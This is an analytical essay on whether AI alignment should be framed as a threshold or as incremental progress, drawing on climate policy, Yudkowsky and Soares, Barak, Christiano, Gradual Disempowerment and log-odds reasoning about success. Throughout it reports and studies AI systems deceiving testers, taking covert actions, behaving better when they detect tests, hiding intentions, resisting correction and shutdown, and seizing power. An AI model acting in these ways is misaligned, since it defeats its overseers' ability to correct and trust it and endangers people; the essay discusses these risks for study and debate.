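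But one of their points of agreement looks rather like a threshold. Both sides accept that the world would stop being normal if "strong AGI" arrived within a decade, though they disagree about whether it will. Strong AGI here means systems that learn, adapt and work independently at least as well as the best humans. The *AI 2027* team adds that the change might begin somewhat before strong AGI, which suggests a fast transition more than a single threshold.

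### The two cases side by side

Ojanen (2025), in *Comparative Analysis of Long‐Term Governance Problems*, compared climate change and AI on eight attributes, including scientific certainty, linearity and cost. Ojanen concluded that climate change might be the harder problem to govern over the long term, because it sets present and future generations against each other more clearly. Both problems could also lock in irreversible changes, through climate tipping points or misaligned advanced AI. The six features in this table bear more directly on the choice between thresholds and increments:

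| Feature | Climate change | Advanced AI | Does the climate lesson transfer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit of measurement | Degrees of warming | None agreed for alignment | Only loosely, until there is a unit |
| Link from cause to harm | Mostly known and gradual | Gradual for many everyday harms, disputed for loss of control | Yes for everyday harms |
| Reversing a crossing | Slow and costly for temperature, impossible for some losses | Often possible for everyday harms, impossible after extinction | Not if the first crossing is final |
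| Number of actors | Billions of emitters | A handful of leading labs and a dozen or two states | Partly, but one actor might cause the whole loss |
| Speed of feedback | Years to centuries | Fast for everyday faults, perhaps too late for loss of control | Only if small failures give warning of large ones |
| Resistance from the danger itself | None | Possible | Not if the system can hide or resist |

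Alignment has no scale comparable to degrees of warming. When the climate scientist Kevin Anderson told Canadian parliamentarians that every fraction of a degree matters, according to openparliament.ca, he could add that missing 1.5°C might mean 1.6°C or 1.7°C. AI developers can count how often a model misbehaves in a test, but the count may mislead. If one model deceives its testers in 1% of trials and the next does so in 0.5%, the second may be half as deceptive, or it may be better at recognising tests. Asterisk's joint statement predicts that, on the current path, AI systems will stay misaligned, often in ways that evaluations miss. The lack of a scale is also a problem for threshold framing, because nobody can say how close a threshold is without one.

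Climate scientists can estimate how much warming a tonne of CO2 causes, and therefore how much a partial cut in emissions would prevent. No such estimate exists for a year of alignment research. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on AI, told Reuters that for climate change "you just stop burning carbon", but for AI "it's not at all clear what you should do" (*AI pioneer says its threat to world may be 'more urgent'*, The Star, 2023). This uncertainty makes it harder to know which efforts count as increments of progress.

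**Reversibility.** Increment framing works well for climate because a world that misses 1.5°C can still try to stop at 1.6°C. Many AI failures also allow another attempt. For example, a company can withdraw a chatbot that flatters its users and train a better one. Human extinction would not allow another attempt because nobody would be left to make it. *To Address AI Risks, Draw Lessons From Climate Change* recommends the climate movement as a model, but says in a footnote that for the more extreme AI risks "there is no prize for partial success".

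*Notes from the other existential risk* suggests that AI might be more tractable than climate change because so few labs and states matter. However, each country's emissions cuts help whatever other countries do. With AI, even if nine developers out of ten are careful, the tenth might still lose control of a system that endangers everyone.

*Why AGI is not like climate change* (2025) argues that the few actors also have worse incentives. It ranks the outcomes for each of two rivals from 1 (worst) to 4 (best). In the long run, two countries that both cut emissions get 4 each, and a country that pollutes while the other cuts gets only 3, so cutting is the better choice if each trusts the other. In the race to AGI, two rivals that both hold back get 3 each, while one that races ahead alone gets 4 because it might gain a permanent advantage. Under this ranking, racing is the better choice whatever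 the other rival does.

The essay is too hopeful about climate change, because it assumes that accumulating damage will eventually make cooperation worthwhile. In Barrett and Dannenberg's experiments, players who faced gradual losses or a very uncertain threshold still left others to pay.

It may also be too pessimistic about AI, as it partly concedes. Racing alone ranks 4 only if the winner can control what it builds. Suppose the ranks are amounts, and a racer gets 4 if it keeps control, which has probability *p*, and 1 if it loses control. Racing against a restrained rival is then worth 4*p* + (1 − *p*), which exceeds the 3 from mutual restraint only if *p* is more than two thirds. A developer who thought *p* was lower than that would prefer restraint, provided the rival showed it too. Fear of a cliff could therefore help rivals cooperate, as a known threshold did in the experiments, but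 only if they shared that fear.

**Feedback.** *Climate Research Agendas Should Account for Anticipated AI Risks*, a preprint addressed to climate researchers, warns that technological risks from AI may arrive sooner than many climate impacts. Speed can help when it reveals mistakes early, and AI developers often learn about ordinary faults soon after a release. It is less clear what these faults show about a possible loss of control. In 2026 many people took a hacking incident involving OpenAI and the AI platform Hugging Face as a warning about autonomous systems. Others replied that it was a test with the guardrails deliberately switched off, as *Notes from the other existential risk* recounts. Climate scientists also argue about what individual disasters show, but they have a long temperature record.

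Unlike the climate, an AI might react to the people who study it. It might hide things from them, a problem researchers don't face even with a glacier as hard to understand as Thwaites. Kasirzadeh explains the usual argument that a system with almost any goal has reason to avoid being switched off and to acquire resources, because both help it reach the goal. Such a system might behave well while people are watching and resist correction later. Apparent progress on alignment could then be an illusion, and experience with ice sheets or coral reefs would not help anyone detect it. Kapoor and Narayanan think people can prevent this by limiting the power they give to AI. *AI 2027* expects such controls to fail as systems become increasingly superhuman.

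The lack of a unit makes the climate lesson hard to apply, but a doctor can tell a patient is getting better without a single measure of health. Irreversibility and resistance are more serious differences, because together they could mean that an apparent improvement doesn't change the result. But they apply mainly to loss of control, so the climate lesson transfers fairly well to harms such as spam and job loss.

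Climate policy has itself suffered from being modelled on policies for other problems. Steve Rayner and Gwyn Prins argued in 2007 that the designers of the Kyoto Protocol had copied treaties on ozone, sulphur emissions and nuclear weapons without noticing how different those problems were. *Merchants of Certainty*, a polemical essay in Asterisk, adds that earlier environmental treaties covered fairly small volumes of substances that were often easy to replace, whereas fossil fuels supplied about 90% of the world's energy in 1990. An AI policy modelled on climate policy could go wrong in the same way.

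Whether the success-or-doom framing misleads depends on facts about AI and the people who work on it, which can't be learned from the comparison with climate. Would a mostly aligned system lead to a mostly good future, or to the same catastrophe as a completely unaligned one? If there are only two outcomes, how much is a small improvement in the odds worth? And has the framing changed which problems researchers choose, or whether they keep working on them?

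## Would a partly aligned AI still be a catastrophe?

Even the best-known pessimists about AI don't think alignment has to be perfect. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute predict that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at almost everything, will kill everyone if companies build it with anything like current methods. But on the book's website, they answer "No" to the question *Do you see alignment as all-or-nothing?* They say engineers who really knew what they were doing could in principle build an AI with some tolerance for error, and it could still bring about an excellent future.

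They add that "partial alignment" is still likely to be catastrophic. They think outcomes cluster at two extremes even though alignment comes in degrees, because an AI with mostly good aims would not produce a mostly good future. They have several separate reasons for this, and a reader can accept some and reject others.

### The gap between Before and After

Yudkowsky and Soares divide AI development into two periods, Before and After. In the first, an AI is too weak to kill everyone and can't resist attempts to change its goals. In the second, it must never try to kill everyone, because it would succeed. Developers have to align the AI Before and rely on that alignment lasting into After, when a failed test would leave nobody to learn from it.

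This argument doesn't require sudden progress. Even if capability rose as smoothly as temperature, some AI would be the first that could win. Yudkowsky and Soares suspect that machine intelligence has thresholds, but call this a guess and say their case doesn't depend on it. In their book's fictional scenario, the AI that causes the catastrophe is not far above human level.

Their example is a co-worker called Bob, in a passage that a reader quoted while discussing *A non-review of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025), an essay by the computer scientist Boaz Barak. Suppose you are considering making Bob dictator of your country, and you first test him as mock dictator of your town. The townspeople can still beat him up and deny him the job, so Bob has good reason to behave well, whatever he really wants. Researchers could try to convince an AI that it had a real chance to take over,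 and see what it did. But to know whether the AI was convinced, they would need a theory of how it thinks, and they couldn't fully test that theory until the chance was real.

Barak, who has worked on alignment at OpenAI, calls this view "binary" and thinks reality is much more continuous. AI systems pass human level at different skills at different times, so he expects no single moment that separates Before from After. He also expects many Bobs, with one generation doing an intern's work, a later one managing other Bobs, and another perhaps running a town and then a province. The catastrophe would come as a surprise only if every Bob hid its intentions perfectly while still making mistakes at everything else, which Barak finds highly unlikely. He expects visible failures that grow over time. Humanity might still explain them away, but it would have had many chances to respond.

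Another participant in the discussion of Barak's essay described a situation in which this would go wrong. Suppose AIs can reliably hide bad intentions at capability level X and can take over at level Y. Researchers can study dishonest AIs only below X, where the AIs are bad at hiding, so the lessons may not apply to AIs above it. If Y comes before X or soon after it, Barak is right that there will be plenty of warning. If X comes long before Y, visible failures will grow for a while and then stop, which will look like success.

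The two sides disagree about whether lessons from AIs that can't take over will fail for AIs that can. A change of conditions doesn't always cause failure. As one participant said, a machine built in America usually works in Australia. Barak would watch which alignment methods keep working as models grow. If many did, that would support his view, at least up to level X. The strongest evidence for the other side would be a model that passed every behavioural test, if researchers then found a hidden aim in its internal workings.

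Critics complain that Yudkowsky and Soares leave little room for evidence. According to *Mechanize Work's essay on Unfalsifiable Doom*, they don't present "a testable theory that can be falsified with data". A milder review in Lawfare lists what will happen before the first superhuman AI among three questions that the book doesn't settle. The complaint has some force, because an argument that all present evidence comes from the wrong period is compatible with almost any good news. But the argument could still be true, and someone who had only ever tested Bob in the town would be in the same position.

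### What does good behaviour 95 percent of the time show?

In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, another page on the book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that alignment "is not a single spectrum". They say that many different sets of aims could produce the same good behaviour today and lead to very different futures. If an AI acts nicely 95 percent of the time, it therefore doesn't follow that the AI is 95 percent nice, or that it would give people a decent share of the future if it took over.

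For instance, an AI might want only high ratings from its users. While it has ordinary powers, being helpful is usually the easiest way to get them, so it behaves well nearly all the time. If it became powerful enough to take over the rating system, or to replace its users with something easier to please, it would no longer need to help anyone, even though its aims hadn't changed. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that people will flourish under a superintelligence only if the outcome it most prefers, among all those it can reach, includes flourishing people.

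Tests of current models find misbehaviour that varies by degree and that developers can reduce. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), researchers from Apollo Research and OpenAI measured how often models took covert actions, such as withholding relevant information. They then trained the models to reason about rules against such actions. The rate fell from 13% to 0.4% in OpenAI's o3 model and from 8.7% to 0.3% in the smaller o4-mini.

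That is a thirtyfold improvement when counted in increments. But the trained models were also more likely to detect tests, and models behaved better when they did. Some of the improvement may therefore disappear outside tests.

Some people expect this kind of progress to continue. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* (2026) reports that Adrià Garriga-Alonso quit a job in AI safety in December 2025 because he thinks current methods will be enough. He argues that progress has been smooth, so no new model will suddenly gain a decisive advantage, and "we can fail at it many times and still be OK". David Dalrymple, a programme director at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, partly because current models are better aligned than he expected.

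Others accept the good news about current models but doubt that it extends to much stronger ones. Jan Leike, who leads an alignment team at the AI company Anthropic, thinks developers can improve their safeguards step by step as models improve, but he also told Transformer that they are still doing alignment "on easy mode" because models aren't really superhuman yet. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, found that basic methods for supervising AI with other AI had worked better than he expected, but he thinks a lot will break once models are far beyond human level. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, expects problems to become particularly likely when AI becomes more powerful than humans, because it will then be able to do many more things, including hide what it is doing.

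So some of the people who work most incrementally also expect something like a threshold. Their position is coherent, because they can work in small steps and still believe that the problem will change later on.

When Barak asked what evidence from current AI would change minds, one participant asked for near-zero failure rates on tasks that models can already do. For example, models would almost never lie in their reasoning or delete a whole codebase. Even that probably wouldn't change the participant's overall view, though it would make the optimists' plans more plausible. Another participant warned against trying to drive such rates to zero, because researchers who think that way will mistake any falling rate for progress.

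Whether a falling failure rate is progress depends on what causes the remaining failures. If they are random slips, halving the rate halves the harm, and partial alignment is as valuable as it looks. If they come from an unintended aim, the rate mostly reflects how often the model sees an opportunity to pursue that aim, and it could jump when opportunities multiply. Researchers can partly tell these cases apart by checking whether a model misbehaves more when it believes that nobody is watching or that the stakes are real, and whether training against one kind of misbehaviour also reduces kinds the training didn't cover. These tests all happen Before, so Yudkowsky and Soares would give them limited weight.

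### Could leaving out one value ruin the future?

The AIs discussed so far only appear to share human values, but Yudkowsky's essay *Value is Fragile* (2009) is about one that really does share nearly all of them. He imagines a mind that has almost all human values but lacks boredom, the desire not to do the same thing over and over. It would find the single best experience and replay it forever.

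Yudkowsky gives two more examples. A mind that valued human feelings but not what they are about would spend eternity feeling that it had made discoveries and found love, without doing either. A mind that valued real discoveries but not conscious experience might make them with nobody there to enjoy them, though he isn't sure that such a mind is possible. "Not every single blow will shatter all value", he writes, but more than one possible omission would do so on its own.

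A missing value does so much damage because a powerful AI would completely give up anything it didn't value for the slightest gain in something it did. People who care little about novelty still get some, since unplanned events keep interrupting them. But an AI that controlled everything and cared nothing for novelty would explore only until further searching was no longer worthwhile, then repeat the best option it had found.

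Suppose the worth of the future depends on ten ingredients, each scored from 0 to 1. If worth is the average of the scores, a future that scores 0 on one ingredient can still be worth 90% of the maximum, but if worth is their product, that future is worth nothing. So the argument holds only if the ingredients multiply, or if everything else depends on a few of them.

But multiplying the ingredients together doesn't by itself limit the future to two possible values. If all ten ingredients score 0.9, the product is 0.35. If they all score 0.8 it is 0.11, and if they all score 0.5 it is 0.001. The product falls steeply and most outcomes are bad, but every improvement still raises it unless some ingredient scores zero, which makes the whole product zero. The philosopher William MacAskill takes something like this middle position in *Better Futures* (2025). He calls an excellent future "fragile"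 and considers worth as a product of factors, but disputes that futures fall into two groups.

Whether an omission ruins the future also depends on what is valuable. If only pleasure matters, a universe that replayed one blissful experience forever might be close to the best possible. Most people would find it a terrible waste, but many would still prefer it to one with nobody in it.

Yudkowsky and Soares don't expect an AI that lacks only the love of novelty. They say that engineers skilled enough to get everything else right could almost surely stop the AI from acting on its own before they had finished. They also don't think anyone must write down every human value, because developers could in principle build an AI that wants to do what people mean, or would mean if they were wiser. In practice, they consider it more important that an AI let people correct it after a mistake, and they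 expect this willingness to be hard to preserve as the AI becomes more capable.

The dispute here is over whether an AI built with current methods would lack some essential value altogether or hold all of them imperfectly. Models learn from vast amounts of human writing, and Garriga-Alonso thinks that they now understand human values "fairly innately". In 2009, researchers had no obvious way to teach a machine even that much. But a model can understand a value without caring about it, as a skilled fraudster does. Yudkowsky and Soares also doubt that good values would survive once an AI began to reflect on and modify itself. Researchers could look for early signs of such a loss by letting models help train their successors and checking which values carry over.

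### Would an AI that cared slightly about people spare them?

In the 2023 post *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares argued that an AI completely indifferent to people would destroy them. It could use the energy in living things, and it would freeze the Earth anyway if it enclosed the sun to collect its light. It would also have reason to stop humanity from building a rival superintelligence. People still keep some horses now that cars have replaced them, but only because some people like horses. Soares thought that making an AI care about humans even a tiny bit was almost as hard as solving the entire alignment problem.

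The alignment researcher Paul Christiano replied to Soares that he put the chance of billions of deaths after an AI takeover at more like 50% than 99%. He guessed that an AI would gain only between a billionth and a trillionth of its resources by killing humanity, and that keeping the Earth habitable might delay its expansion by about a month. With so little at stake for the AI, even a very weak preference could decide whether it spared people.

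A trillionth of the world economy is about $100 a year. Christiano noted that humanity would happily spend more than that on many things, including the environment and the good treatment of fictional characters. He thought that minds acquire their preferences messily, which is partly why alignment is difficult, and he knew of no plausible account of AI psychology that would let us be confident an AI wouldn't care about humans at all.

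He still thought an AI might well kill people for other reasons. If several AIs were at war, one of them could lose everything by delaying a few days, so it might not stop to spare anyone. An AI might also be too weak to win without killing people. Or it might want something incompatible with human survival, such as turning the Earth into a giant data centre.

Soares agreed that an AI might well care a little about "something kinda like humans", but he expected it to build an improved imitation of humanity, which he counted as killing us. He observed that people who love nature might still redesign it to remove the suffering of wild animals.

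Yudkowsky and Soares later developed this reply. Suppose an AI devotes a billionth of the universe to "free people getting what they want". It might grant every wish, including somebody's wish for humanity to end. It might hold people for ever to the values of the 2020s. It might count all animals as people and build a paradise for nematode worms, the most numerous of them. Yudkowsky and Soares use these examples to illustrate the many ways an AI could care slightly about people, and think very few of those ways would lead to a wonderful future.

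This argument rules out a wonderful future more convincingly than a tolerable one. People survive in several of the examples, and a world stuck with the values of the 2020s would be about as good as ours. The outcome also depends on what the AI cares about. Someone who likes the look of cows might replace them with prettier ones, while someone who cares slightly about what the cows want would mostly leave them alone. A commenter on Soares's post thought that AIs shaped by human culture might acquire the second kind of concern, and so avoid harming existing humans while having no wish to create new ones.

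So Christiano and Soares mainly disagree about whether an AI with slight concern for people would care about actual people and their wishes or about something that resembles people. Current models offer only indirect evidence. Researchers could give a model the power and a reason to override someone's wishes, then see whether it respects those wishes or substitutes its own judgment of what the person ought to want. If it reliably respected them, that would support Christiano's view, though a superintelligence might still behave differently.

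They also differ over what counts as a middling outcome. Soares told Christiano that he hadn't thought much about whether humanity might end up with a spare asteroid or in an alien zoo, because it mattered so little compared with the rest of the universe. Forethought, the research organisation where MacAskill works, estimates that roughly 10²² star systems are within reach. If an AI left humanity the solar system and took everything else, humanity would keep about one part in 10²² of what it might have had. That share is practically zero if value is added up across the universe, but it covers nearly everything at stake for anyone who mainly wants their family to live.

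Christiano cares about the larger loss too, and called both a 10% and a 90% chance of billions of deaths unacceptable. But the loss a speaker has in mind affects what they should tell people. One commenter argued that telling people they will almost certainly die would be misleading if the speaker's real worry is the distant universe. The commenter compared this to climate activists falsely claiming that everyone will die soon after the world misses an emissions target.

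Another commenter gave rough odds for what would follow a takeover by a misaligned AI, later revising them to a 40% chance that it kills more than half of humanity and a 20% chance that it kills more than 99%. By those figures, at least half of humanity would survive in 60% of cases, and between 50% and 99% would die in another 20%. These guesses don't divide the outcomes into two clusters.

In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne also rank outcomes by severity. The worst is extinction, followed by a drastic fall in population that lasts for thousands of years, a loss of autonomy in which people can no longer make meaningful choices, and a loss of control in which AI governs but leaves people much freedom in their private lives. To estimate the chance of doom, they count the first three as failures to survive and the last as survival, but they say readers can draw the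 line elsewhere. Like 1.5°C, their line is a useful cutoff within a range of outcomes.

### Can people lose control by degrees?

In all these arguments, an AI takes over at some definite point. Christiano described a slower route in his 2019 essay *What failure looks like*. In his scenario, AI makes society much better at pursuing what it can measure, such as a low number of reported crimes, than what people want, such as safety. Each step looks like an improvement, but people gradually lose the ability to steer society. The essay also describes a second danger, in which AI systems that seek influence become common and then suddenly fail together.

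*Gradual Disempowerment* gives an economic mechanism for the slow route. Governments and markets serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but also because governments and markets depend on human work. Wages and other payments for labour have made up around 60% of the US economy for over a century. If AI did most of the work, by default that money would go elsewhere and people would lose much of their influence as consumers. A state funded by taxes on AI profits would have less reason to represent its citizens.

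Kulveit, Douglas and their co-authors distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people remain well off, perhaps richer than today, but direct a shrinking share of economic activity. In absolute disempowerment, AI systems outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until people struggle to meet basic needs. They warn that aligning each system with its developer's intentions is not sufficient to prevent this. So even a fully aligned AI might not lead to a good future.

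This seems to fit increment framing, because a society could lose a tenth of its influence, or half. But according to the paper, the loss probably wouldn't stop there. Companies that grew richer by replacing people would use their money to weaken laws that protected human jobs, which would make it easier to replace more people.

Kasirzadeh's accumulative catastrophe also has intermediate states. Kasirzadeh draws it as a jagged line, on which society partly recovers from some shocks while becoming more fragile overall. But society only passes through these states on its way to collapse.

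The danger depends on whether a partial loss of control can be stable. As with melting ice, that depends on whether each loss leads to another at least as large. Evidence on this will be easier to gather than evidence about a superintelligence's hidden aims, because much of it will be in ordinary statistics. If labour's share of income fell from 60% to 40% and then held steady, while elections still changed what governments did, a partial loss of control would look stable. If each fall made the next one harder to resist, Kasirzadeh and *Gradual Disempowerment* would look right. In either case, people would have many chances to act before losing control entirely, so partial measures could help far more here than against a sudden takeover.

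### Is the future either nearly perfect or nearly worthless?

The philosopher Nick Bostrom has proposed, as a rule of thumb, that people who want to benefit the world impartially should maximise the chance of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. The rule makes most sense if all OK outcomes are about equally good. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), by MacAskill and Guive Assadi, calls the assumption behind this rule Dichotomy: the value of the future is almost certain to be either close to zero or very high, and nothing we do can move it to somewhere in between.

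MacAskill and Assadi split the benefit of any action into two parts. Let *P* be the chance of avoiding catastrophe and *K* the average value of the future if we do. If an action changes these from *P₀* and *K₀* to *P₁* and *K₁*, then:

benefit = (*P₁* − *P₀*) × *K₀* + *P₁* × (*K₁* − *K₀*)

The first part comes from making catastrophe less likely, and the second from making the future better if we avoid it. If Dichotomy is true, the second part is always tiny.

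Their example is a world government that would cut the risk of extinction by bioterrorism from 1% to 0%, but would also make the future permanently 5% worse by reducing diversity and increasing control over citizens. If a good future is worth 100, the lower risk adds 0.01 × 100 = 1 and the worse future adds 1 × (95 − 100) = −5. The world government does more harm than good, yet under Bostrom's rule we should choose it.

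MacAskill and Assadi examine three defences of Dichotomy. The first, suggested by Bostrom, is that any sufficiently good civilisation might drift towards the best one over time. They reply that an immortal dictator could learn what was right and not care, or avoid finding out. The second is that value has a low upper limit, so a happy and peaceful civilisation on Earth would already be close to it. But suffering doesn't seem to have a similar limit, so bad futures could still differ enormously. The third is that every use of resources other than the best is worth almost nothing by comparison. MacAskill and Assadi are undecided about this one.

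Their more general objection applies even if it is true. Different groups might divide the universe between them, and only some might use their share well. If the groups that used their share well held 30% of the resources, and value simply added up, the future would be worth about 30% of the best possible one. Raising their share to 31% would then be an incremental improvement.

In a discussion of *Against Maxipok*, a shorter post on the same argument, one reader objected that most ways of permanently setting the future's course would leave it less than 10% as good as it could have been. Such outcomes would count as existential catastrophes, so Bostrom's rule would already cover them. The reader made an exception for a universe divided equally between a civilisation that used it well and one that didn't. The objection supports the rule more than it supports Dichotomy, because futures worth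 anywhere from 10% to 100% of the best would still all count as OK.

Yudkowsky and Soares could agree with MacAskill and Assadi that futures under human control vary widely in value, and still maintain that every future under a misaligned superintelligence is worth almost nothing. The two pairs disagree only about whether power might be divided between aligned and misaligned AIs, or between AIs and people. Commenters on Soares's post noticed that he wrote of "the AI", as if there would be only one. Others replied that several AIs could make a deal with each other that excluded humanity.

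A division would help people only if they, or AIs that cared about them, were strong enough to claim a share and keep it. MacAskill and Assadi think keeping it may be feasible, because the distances between stars could make a star system easier to defend than to attack. But any division would have to begin on Earth, where a single misaligned AI might be able to kill everyone first. Whether a partly aligned group of AIs could lead to a partly good future therefore depends partly on how far the leading AI is ahead of its rivals, and on whether defences against cyberattacks and engineered diseases keep up with the means of attack.

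## If the outcome is all or nothing, do small improvements count?

A patient who will either survive an operation or die still benefits from a surgeon who raises the chance of survival from 60% to 65%. Likewise, alignment research can be valuable even if AI leads to either a good future or the loss of everything. Suppose the good future is worth *V*, the alternative is worth nothing, and the chance of success is *p*. Each extra percentage point of *p* then adds 1% of *V* to the expected value, *p* × *V*, whether it takes the chance from 2% to 3% or from 50% to 51%.

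So small efforts can still count when the outcome is all or nothing. But a small effort is worth much only if it noticeably changes the probability of success, and Yudkowsky has argued for years that it won't when a project is in bad enough shape.

### The logistic success curve

He explained why in a fictional conversation from 2017, *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Amber has invested in a company building drones to buy and sell goods in countries with poor markets. It has raised $100 million, but its head has barely considered that somebody might trick the drones into handing over money. Amber begs Coral, a security expert, to advise him. She says that even raising the chance of a secure product from 0% to 10% would be very valuable.

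Coral replies that hard work often multiplies the odds of success instead of adding percentage points. The odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. If they start at 1,000,000 to 1 against, tactful advice might improve them fivefold, to 200,000 to 1 against. Rounded to a tenth of a percent, the chance of success is still 0.0%. If the project had started with a 15% chance, Coral would have thought it sensible to look for ways to reach 30% or even 80%.

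The log-odds is the logarithm of the odds, so multiplying the odds by a fixed factor always adds the same amount to the log-odds. The graph of probability against log-odds is the logistic curve, an S shape that is nearly flat close to 0% and 100% and steepest at 50%.

Its steepness follows from the definition of odds. If the odds are *o*, then *p* = *o*/(1 + *o*). A tiny increase in *o* raises *p* by 1/(1 + *o*)² times that increase. A tiny increase in the natural logarithm of *o* raises *o* itself by *o* times that increase. Multiplying the two gives *o*/(1 + *o*)², which equals *p*(1 − *p*). For small changes, therefore:

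gain in probability ≈ gain in log-odds × *p*(1 − *p*)

Adding 0.1 to the log-odds, which improves the odds by about a tenth, adds 2.5 percentage points to a 50% chance but only 0.2 points to a 2% chance. For larger changes it is more accurate to work with the odds directly. Here is what happens when they double:

| Chance of success before | Odds before | Odds after | Chance of success after | Gain in percentage points |
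|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1 to 999 | 2 to 999 | 0.2% | 0.1 |
| 2% | 1 to 49 | 2 to 49 | 3.9% | 1.9 |
| 15% | 3 to 17 | 6 to 17 | 26.1% | 11.1 |
| 50% | 1 to 1 | 2 to 1 | 66.7% | 16.7 |
| 98% | 49 to 1 | 98 to 1 | 99.0% | 1.0 |

The last row shows that confident optimists have as little to gain from a small improvement as confident pessimists do. A small improvement matters most to people who think the outcome could easily go either way.

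This argument assumes, but does not prove, that a year of alignment research multiplies the odds of success by the same factor wherever it starts. Coral says only that success "often" follows the curve this assumption produces. If a year of research always added two percentage points instead, the curve would have no flat part where more research barely raises the chance of success.

### "Death with Dignity"

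On 1 April 2022 Yudkowsky published a post announcing that MIRI's new strategy was "Death with Dignity". The title was partly a joke, but his pessimism was real. He thought humanity so unlikely to survive advanced AI that doubling its chances would only take them "from 0% to 0%", and few people can stay motivated by that. He therefore suggested trying instead to help humanity die with slightly more dignity, which he defined as the log-odds of survival. A project that doubles the odds adds one "bit" of dignity, however low the odds were.

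Despite its name, the post argues against giving up. Yudkowsky answers the question of whether dignity means accepting death and abandoning a hopeless fight by asking how that would increase the log-odds.

The unit makes sense because improvements build on one another. If somebody improved the drone company's odds fivefold nine times in a row, the odds would go from 1,000,000 to 1 against to about 2 to 1 in favour. The first improvement would add 0.0004 percentage points to the chance of success, and the ninth would add 38, taking it from 28% to 66%. But without the other eight, the ninth would have added only 0.0004 points too. Anyone who judged each step by its immediate effect on the probability would see little reason to take the first, whereas every step counts equally in log-odds.

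As a final goal, though, maximising log-odds can lead to bad choices, as one reader of the post showed. A gamble that is equally likely to leave humanity with a 0.1% or a 1% chance of survival is better than a plan that leaves it with a 0.5% chance, because the gamble gives a 0.55% chance overall. But the average of the gamble's two log-odds corresponds to a chance of only about 0.3%, so someone trying to maximise average log-odds would choose the plan and make extinction slightly more likely. The same person might avoid learning whether the situation was better or worse than it seemed, because finding out is a gamble of this kind.

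Another participant sensibly suggested that people use log-odds to choose the next step and probability to judge where all the steps lead. Yudkowsky's account of his working life fits this. He says he fought hardest when survival seemed to have about a 50% chance, because the curve of probability against log-odds is steepest there. If only log-odds had mattered to him, a one-bit gain then would have been worth no more than the same gain later.

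Yudkowsky also warns against assuming that an unpromising plan will work because everyone is dead anyway if it fails. He thinks people who reason this way rarely stop at one assumption. A plan that relies on three independent assumptions, each with a 20% chance of being true, is a plan for 0.8% of possible futures. He expects that if humanity survives, it will be because something turned out easier than expected and people who had been honest about the danger were ready to take advantage of it. On this view, better tools for seeing inside AI systems are worth having even if nobody yet has a complete plan that uses them.

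### How do the parts of success fit together?

One reason to expect effort to multiply the chance of success is that several things may all have to go right. Suppose researchers must find a way to align advanced AI, the leading companies must use it, and governments must stop everyone else from releasing something dangerous. If each has a 30% chance and they are independent, the chance of all three is 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 2.7%. Raising one of them by ten percentage points, to 40%, raises the total by only 0.9 points, to 3.6%, because the other two hold together only 9% of the time.

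If success requires three independent conditions, each with a 30% chance of being met, the overall chance is 2.7%. Raising one condition to 40% increases that chance by a third, to 3.6%, and makes progress on the other two more valuable. Raising all three to 40% brings the overall chance to 6.4%, a gain of 3.7 points, although each improvement on its own would have added only 0.9.

However, the conditions are unlikely to be independent. A world competent enough to meet one of them will probably be better at meeting the others. In the extreme case, all three hold in the same 30% of possible futures, so the overall chance is 30% rather than 2.7%. But raising only one of them to 40% would then add nothing, because the other two would fail in all the extra cases. Correlation between the conditions therefore raises the overall chance of success, but it also makes improving only one condition less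 useful.

More progress in one area may also make up for less in another. One model posted on the Effective Altruism Forum treats the outcome as all or nothing, assuming that deploying an unaligned AGI would almost certainly kill everyone. In the model, survival requires 100 points, which can come from technical safety, careful deployment decisions, and coordination between developers. A split of 33, 33 and 34 would be enough, and so would 90, 5 and 5. One area can't fully replace the others, because even a cheap and easy technical solution is useless if companies don't adopt it.

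The model doesn't include probabilities, but suppose the total is equally likely to end up anywhere from 50 to 110 points. It then has a 10 in 60 chance, or 17%, of reaching the 100 needed for survival. Six more points, from any of the three sources, would shift the range to 56–116 and raise the chance to 27%. Each extra point adds about 1.7 percentage points, even though everyone still dies if the total falls one point short.

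If the total were instead certain to fall between 10 and 70, adding six points would achieve nothing, and adding thirty would only bring the top of the range up to the bar. The outcome is still binary and the efforts are still interchangeable. Small gains are worthless here only because the total is certain to fall well short of the bar, and they would start to matter if other people added enough points to bring the bar within range.

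*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) gives a reason to doubt that technical work could ever supply nearly all the points. It argues that AI agents that each seem aligned can still cause harm together, and that rare failures add up across a society. A system that failed once in a million uses would fail 1,000 times a day if people used it a billion times a day. The paper therefore recommends investing in more resilient institutions now, without waiting for a solution to alignment that may never come. In the points model, a more resilient society would need fewer points to survive because it could absorb some failures. Resilience would help much less against a superintelligence that was trying to kill everyone.

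### How close is the bar?

Yudkowsky's curve and the 100-point bar can describe the same situation. When the bar's position is uncertain, the chance of having done enough rises gradually as safety work accumulates, just as the chance of crossing an ice sheet's unknown threshold rises gradually with temperature. If estimates of the bar cluster around some amount, the curve is S-shaped and steepest where the bar is most likely to be. People who agree that the outcome is binary can therefore still disagree about whether a small improvement matters, because they disagree about how likely the bar is to be near present efforts.

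Even researchers within MIRI disagree about the chance of failure. Five who answered a survey in about 2021 put it at 66%, 70%, 70%, 96% and 98%. By the formula above, the same small gain in log-odds adds about eleven times as much to the chance of success if the chance of failure is 66% as it does if the chance is 98%.

Doubt about who is right also favours small improvements. Suppose you are 90% sure that humanity's odds are as bad as the drone company's, and give a 10% chance that they are even. Doubling the odds would add almost nothing in the first case and 16.7 percentage points in the second, or about 1.7 points overall. So someone who thinks the bar is probably out of reach still has good reason to care about small improvements, unless they are nearly certain of it.

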